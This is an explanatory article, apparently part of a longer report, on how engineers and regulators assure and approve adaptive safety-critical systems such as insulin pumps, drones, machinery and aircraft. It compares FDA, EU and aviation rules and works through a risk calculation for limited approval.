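If engineers cannot prepare every option in advance, software can check new ones as they arise. In the ENTRUST method, engineers leave gaps in the safety case, and the managing part fills them with evidence it generates while the system runs. Much of this evidence comes from model checking, in which software explores every state a model can reach and tests whether a requirement holds, or calculates how likely it is to hold. When a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down, the vehicle generates new combinations of speed and sensors and uses model checking to test them before choosing one.

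The check relies on the model. In one scenario from the hazard analysis, the vehicle's model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so the vehicle chooses a speed too high for its sensors and records bad measurements. Diemert and Weber also observe that the published tests of ENTRUST seem to focus on reliability and performance, so they provide little evidence about safety.

The drone software in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* rebuilds a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into an accident, whenever its components change. The new tree includes possible attacks, and the software uses it to calculate the risk of each hazard. A simple example has the drone hitting a person if a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7) or if it goes out of control because of a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). If these causes are independent, the probability of a collision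 is

1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88.

A better radio link that cut the probability of lost messages to 0.1 would reduce the risk only to about 0.78, so dealing with the rotor would make more sense. But experts draw the fault tree by hand, so the software can recalculate the risk of known hazards but cannot discover new ones.

Proofs have a similar limit, because they hold only as long as their assumptions do. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. Its designers can prove that every request eventually succeeds and that only one device has access at a time, assuming that nobody locks the connection. If somebody does lock it, the proof no longer guarantees anything, not even that only one device has access at a time.

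Georgescu and colleagues developed software that revises the assumptions to fit what has happened, while weakening the guarantees as little as possible. In this case, assuming that the connection always unlocks eventually is enough. In their case studies, they found revisions that kept all the original guarantees. A regulator would still need to know whether the new assumption is true, and a single observed violation cannot establish that the connection will always unlock.

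### Three guarantees

Bellman and colleagues propose three classes of guarantee for self-aware systems:

- **Handling of faults.** Engineers trace the paths to each critical failure and show that the system avoids or reduces it. A bad decision by the adaptive software counts as a possible cause, just like a broken part.
- **Minimum self-protection.** The system can put itself into a safe condition when something unexpected happens, as spacecraft do.
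- **Minimum acceptable performance.** The system keeps enough resources for its essential functions. A pump might reserve enough battery power to deliver background insulin until morning, and stop its pattern analysis if necessary.

These guarantees suit the pump better than requiring complete predictability, but they can conflict with each other. Suspending insulin protects the wearer from an overdose but also interrupts the pump's essential function.

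Bellman and colleagues also raise a harder problem. If a system's ability to monitor itself can change, the system has to verify that ability and determine which guarantees it can still give. They ask whether designers can define such a check in advance, but leave the question open.

### Medical devices in the United States

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The maker describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan for an AI-enabled device should cover the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their expected effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission for each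 one.

Suppose the maker of an insulin pump wants to retrain its dosing software every year. The plan might state which parts of the software can change and what data the maker will use, and require that each new version cause no more low blood sugar than the last. The maker could release a new version to patients only if it met that requirement, and would need the usual review for any kind of change the plan didn't cover.

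The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between devices. It could therefore cover a pump that learns from its wearer, which would usually be a Type III adaptation. The maker's difficulty is designing a test that the pump can run on itself and that the FDA will trust. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the eligible types of change stayed almost the same between the draft guidance and the first final version, although the FDA widened the title from machine learning to AI.

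### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that makers can assess most machinery themselves, but six higher-risk categories need an outside assessment. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

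The regulation therefore allows learning in safety functions, with an independent check. The maker must also set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, so learning within the planned limits would presumably not count.

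The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, suggests that the term may include components that finished learning before they went on sale, because training makes their behaviour complex and hard to predict. On that reading, a camera system that uses a fixed neural network to detect workers would need the same outside assessment as one that keeps learning. Diemert and Weber would not count the fixed system as adaptive.

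The law changed again in 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of the main high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The change came into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must now add the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These include quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

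The Commission has until August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection until then. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, and which keeps no record that could explain the failure. Makers can follow standards written for the AI Act during the transition, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create protection the law does not guarantee.

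The AI Act's duties for machinery were originally due to start in August 2027, so the delay is about a year if the Commission uses all its time. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving safety functions are due to apply before August 2027.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities distinguish systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, but not models that continue to learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety makes the same distinction, between "learned" and "learning" AI, because the usual methods depend on the approved version being the one that flies.

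Some kinds of adaptation can still be approved. Authorities have long approved airliners that switch to simpler flight controls when their sensors disagree, as the A330 did on Air France flight 447. Developers can also train a new model on the ground using flight data, then submit that version for approval.

| | Switching between tested behaviours | New versions trained by the maker | Learning during use |
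|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Allowed after normal review | Allowed without a new submission if an approved plan covers them | Possible if an approved plan covers automatic changes |
| EU machinery | Allowed, usually on the maker's own assessment | Probably needs outside assessment for safety functions, on Intertek's reading | Needs outside assessment for safety functions, and must stay within set limits |
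| European and US aircraft | Allowed after normal certification | Possible if the maker freezes each version for approval | Outside the current guidance on AI |

The differences partly reflect how much oversight each authority can leave to others. A doctor can watch how one patient responds to a pump, whereas an airliner carries hundreds of people and the same model may be used on thousands of aircraft.

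### If nobody can prove that it is safe

Regulators can refuse to approve a system that lacks proof of safety. This keeps the burden of proof on makers and gives them a reason to improve their methods. If regulators approved systems on promising arguments alone, few companies would pay for long trials.

Refusing to approve an adaptive system also carries risk, because people keep using the existing machine. Bellman and colleagues mention the case of some older Medtronic insulin pumps, whose fixed behaviour had passed review before the threats around them changed. In June 2019 the FDA warned that attackers could take control of these pumps. Medtronic could not adequately fix them with a software update, so patients had to change to other models.

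An example with invented numbers shows what a regulator might gain from a middle course. Suppose 100,000 people use the fixed-rule pump, which has a risk of 0.1 a year on the scale used earlier. A new adaptive pump has a 90% chance of having a risk of about 0.02 and a 10% chance of having a risk of 0.4, so its expected risk is about 0.06. After a year of use, the regulator learns which risk is the real one, and either keeps the new pump if it is safer or goes back to the old one if it is not.

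| Decision | Expected harm over five years | Harm if the adaptive pump is the dangerous kind |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Approve for 20,000 people, then decide | 21,200 | 56,000 |
| Approve for everybody, then decide | 18,000 | 80,000 |

Limited approval gains most of the expected benefit and, if the pump is the dangerous kind, avoids most of the extra harm. It does better in this calculation because the regulator can tell the two kinds of pump apart. If an overdose scores 1,000, the dangerous kind would cause about eight overdoses a year among 20,000 people, while the safer kind would probably cause at most one. With only 1,000 people, even the dangerous pump would probably cause no overdose in the first year, so the regulator would learn almost nothing.

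The calculation also assumes that makers report harm honestly and that the regulator can withdraw the pump quickly. ANSM stopped the French trial of Medtrum's closed-loop pump partly because of poor reporting of adverse events, so reliable reporting can't be taken for granted. Refusing approval is easier to defend for a machine that can't be recalled or whose first failure could kill hundreds of people.

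The case for approval is also weaker if the maker could get most of the benefit from a more modest design. An insulin pump that learns its wearer's sensitivity might be hard to approve, while one that chooses among twenty tested profiles could be a Type I adaptation. The regulator should compare the learning pump with both that design and the fixed-rule one.

### Has any authority required self-monitoring?

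Authorities already require some forms of self-monitoring, so the question Bellman and colleagues ask about insulin pumps is not purely hypothetical. Since 2019, the FDA's special rules for pumps that take commands from separate dosing software have required the maker to ensure safe treatment when the pump and software lose contact. The pump therefore has to detect the lost connection and respond to it.

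United Nations Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. To gain approval under the regulation, such a system must check itself continuously for failures, ask the driver to take over when necessary, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

The United States has required electronic stability control on all new cars since September 2011. The system compares where the driver is steering with where the car is actually going, and brakes individual wheels if the car starts to skid. When NHTSA adopted the rule in 2007, it estimated that the technology would prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes in ordinary cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles.

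These rules require a machine to detect particular problems and respond in ways that engineers can test beforehand. None of them requires it to learn during use. NHTSA could also base its estimate on crash records, because manufacturers had been selling cars with stability control for years before it became compulsory. Those records would not have existed if regulators had kept the cars off the road until somebody proved the benefit.
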